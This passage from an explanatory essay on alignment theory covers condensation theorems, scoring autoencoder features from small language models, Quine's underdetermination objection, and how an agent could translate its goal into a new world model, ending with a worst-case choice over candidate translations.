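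Eisenstat proved that two representations must agree if both get perfect scores on every question. Specifically, for any set of words, the pieces of information in one representation that are about every word in the set, including those that are also about other words, together determine the corresponding pieces in the other. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this theorem, in which only one piece of information is shared.

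A perfect score requires every observation to reveal all the shared information about it. In the example, "cat" reveals that the topic is animals. Real data rarely meet this requirement. If points on a map form clusters, for instance, a single point shows only roughly where its cluster's centre is. Eisenstat has a weaker theorem for imperfect scores, which allows some information to leak into neighbouring concepts. *Research Directions in Condensation* describes current work on almost perfect representations.

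The theory defines a good representation but gives no method for finding one. *Elementary Condensation* therefore scored features that standard methods had extracted from small language models. One of these methods, a sparse autoencoder, looks for many features that are each rarely active. On artificial data with known yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score.

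It did worse than a simpler method, principal component analysis, when the shared information was which of 50 words had come first. Its four best features each recognised a single word and together carried less than 0.6 bits. The features from principal component analysis were each active for about a fifth of the words, so four of them can carry up to 2.9 bits.

These results show that the score can rank methods sensibly on small examples. They don't test whether two good representations of the same data contain the same concepts, which is what matters for translating a goal. The post acknowledges this and suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their features.

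### Is there a right translation?

A sceptic can object that these methods look for something that doesn't exist. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make the same predictions about everything observable but have completely different internal structures. If so, perhaps no fact determines which objects in a new theory are the diamonds of the old one.

Yudkowsky responds to this kind of worry with the principle of *rescuing the utility function*: by default, learning what things are made of should not change what we value. Suppose someone values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should go on valuing warmth and look for it in that motion, rather than decide that nothing is really warm because no single particle is, and that their life has lost its point. The principle is a claim about what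 an agent ought to do, and he doesn't offer an algorithm for doing it.

Quine's point leaves more room for such a rescue than it seems to. De Blanc's four locations can be matched one-to-one with four others in 24 ways, but only one of these preserves both how the agent moves and what it sees. Structure doesn't determine the match when an object has no distinctive effects, like the happiness of Anna's friend, or when the new theory draws a distinction that the old one lacked, like the one between isotopes. If the object of the goal turns out not to exist, as when the ghost in the attic is only the wind, there may be nothing left to rescue.

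In everyday life, leaving the choice between definitions open often does no harm. Someone who wants a room at 20°C can define warmth by the average energy of the air molecules or by the reading of a good thermometer, and will set the heating the same way. But an agent that maximises something looks for the most extreme option. Suppose two definitions of diamond agree about 990 plans out of 1,000, but under one of them the other ten plans score twice as high as the best of the 990. An agent that uses this definition will choose one of those ten, however reasonable the definition seems in ordinary cases.

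As a precaution, the agent can keep every plausible translation of its goal and choose the plan with the best worst case, as an infra-Bayesian agent does with its distributions. Suppose it can make either 100 grams of diamond from carbon-14 or 60 grams from ordinary carbon. The first option is worth 100 if "carbon" includes carbon-14 and 0 if it doesn't, while the second is worth 60 either way. The agent therefore makes the ordinary diamond, which may lose it 40 grams but avoids the risk of making something worthless. This works only if the agent's list includes an acceptable translation, so it needs a form of realizability for meanings as well as for facts.
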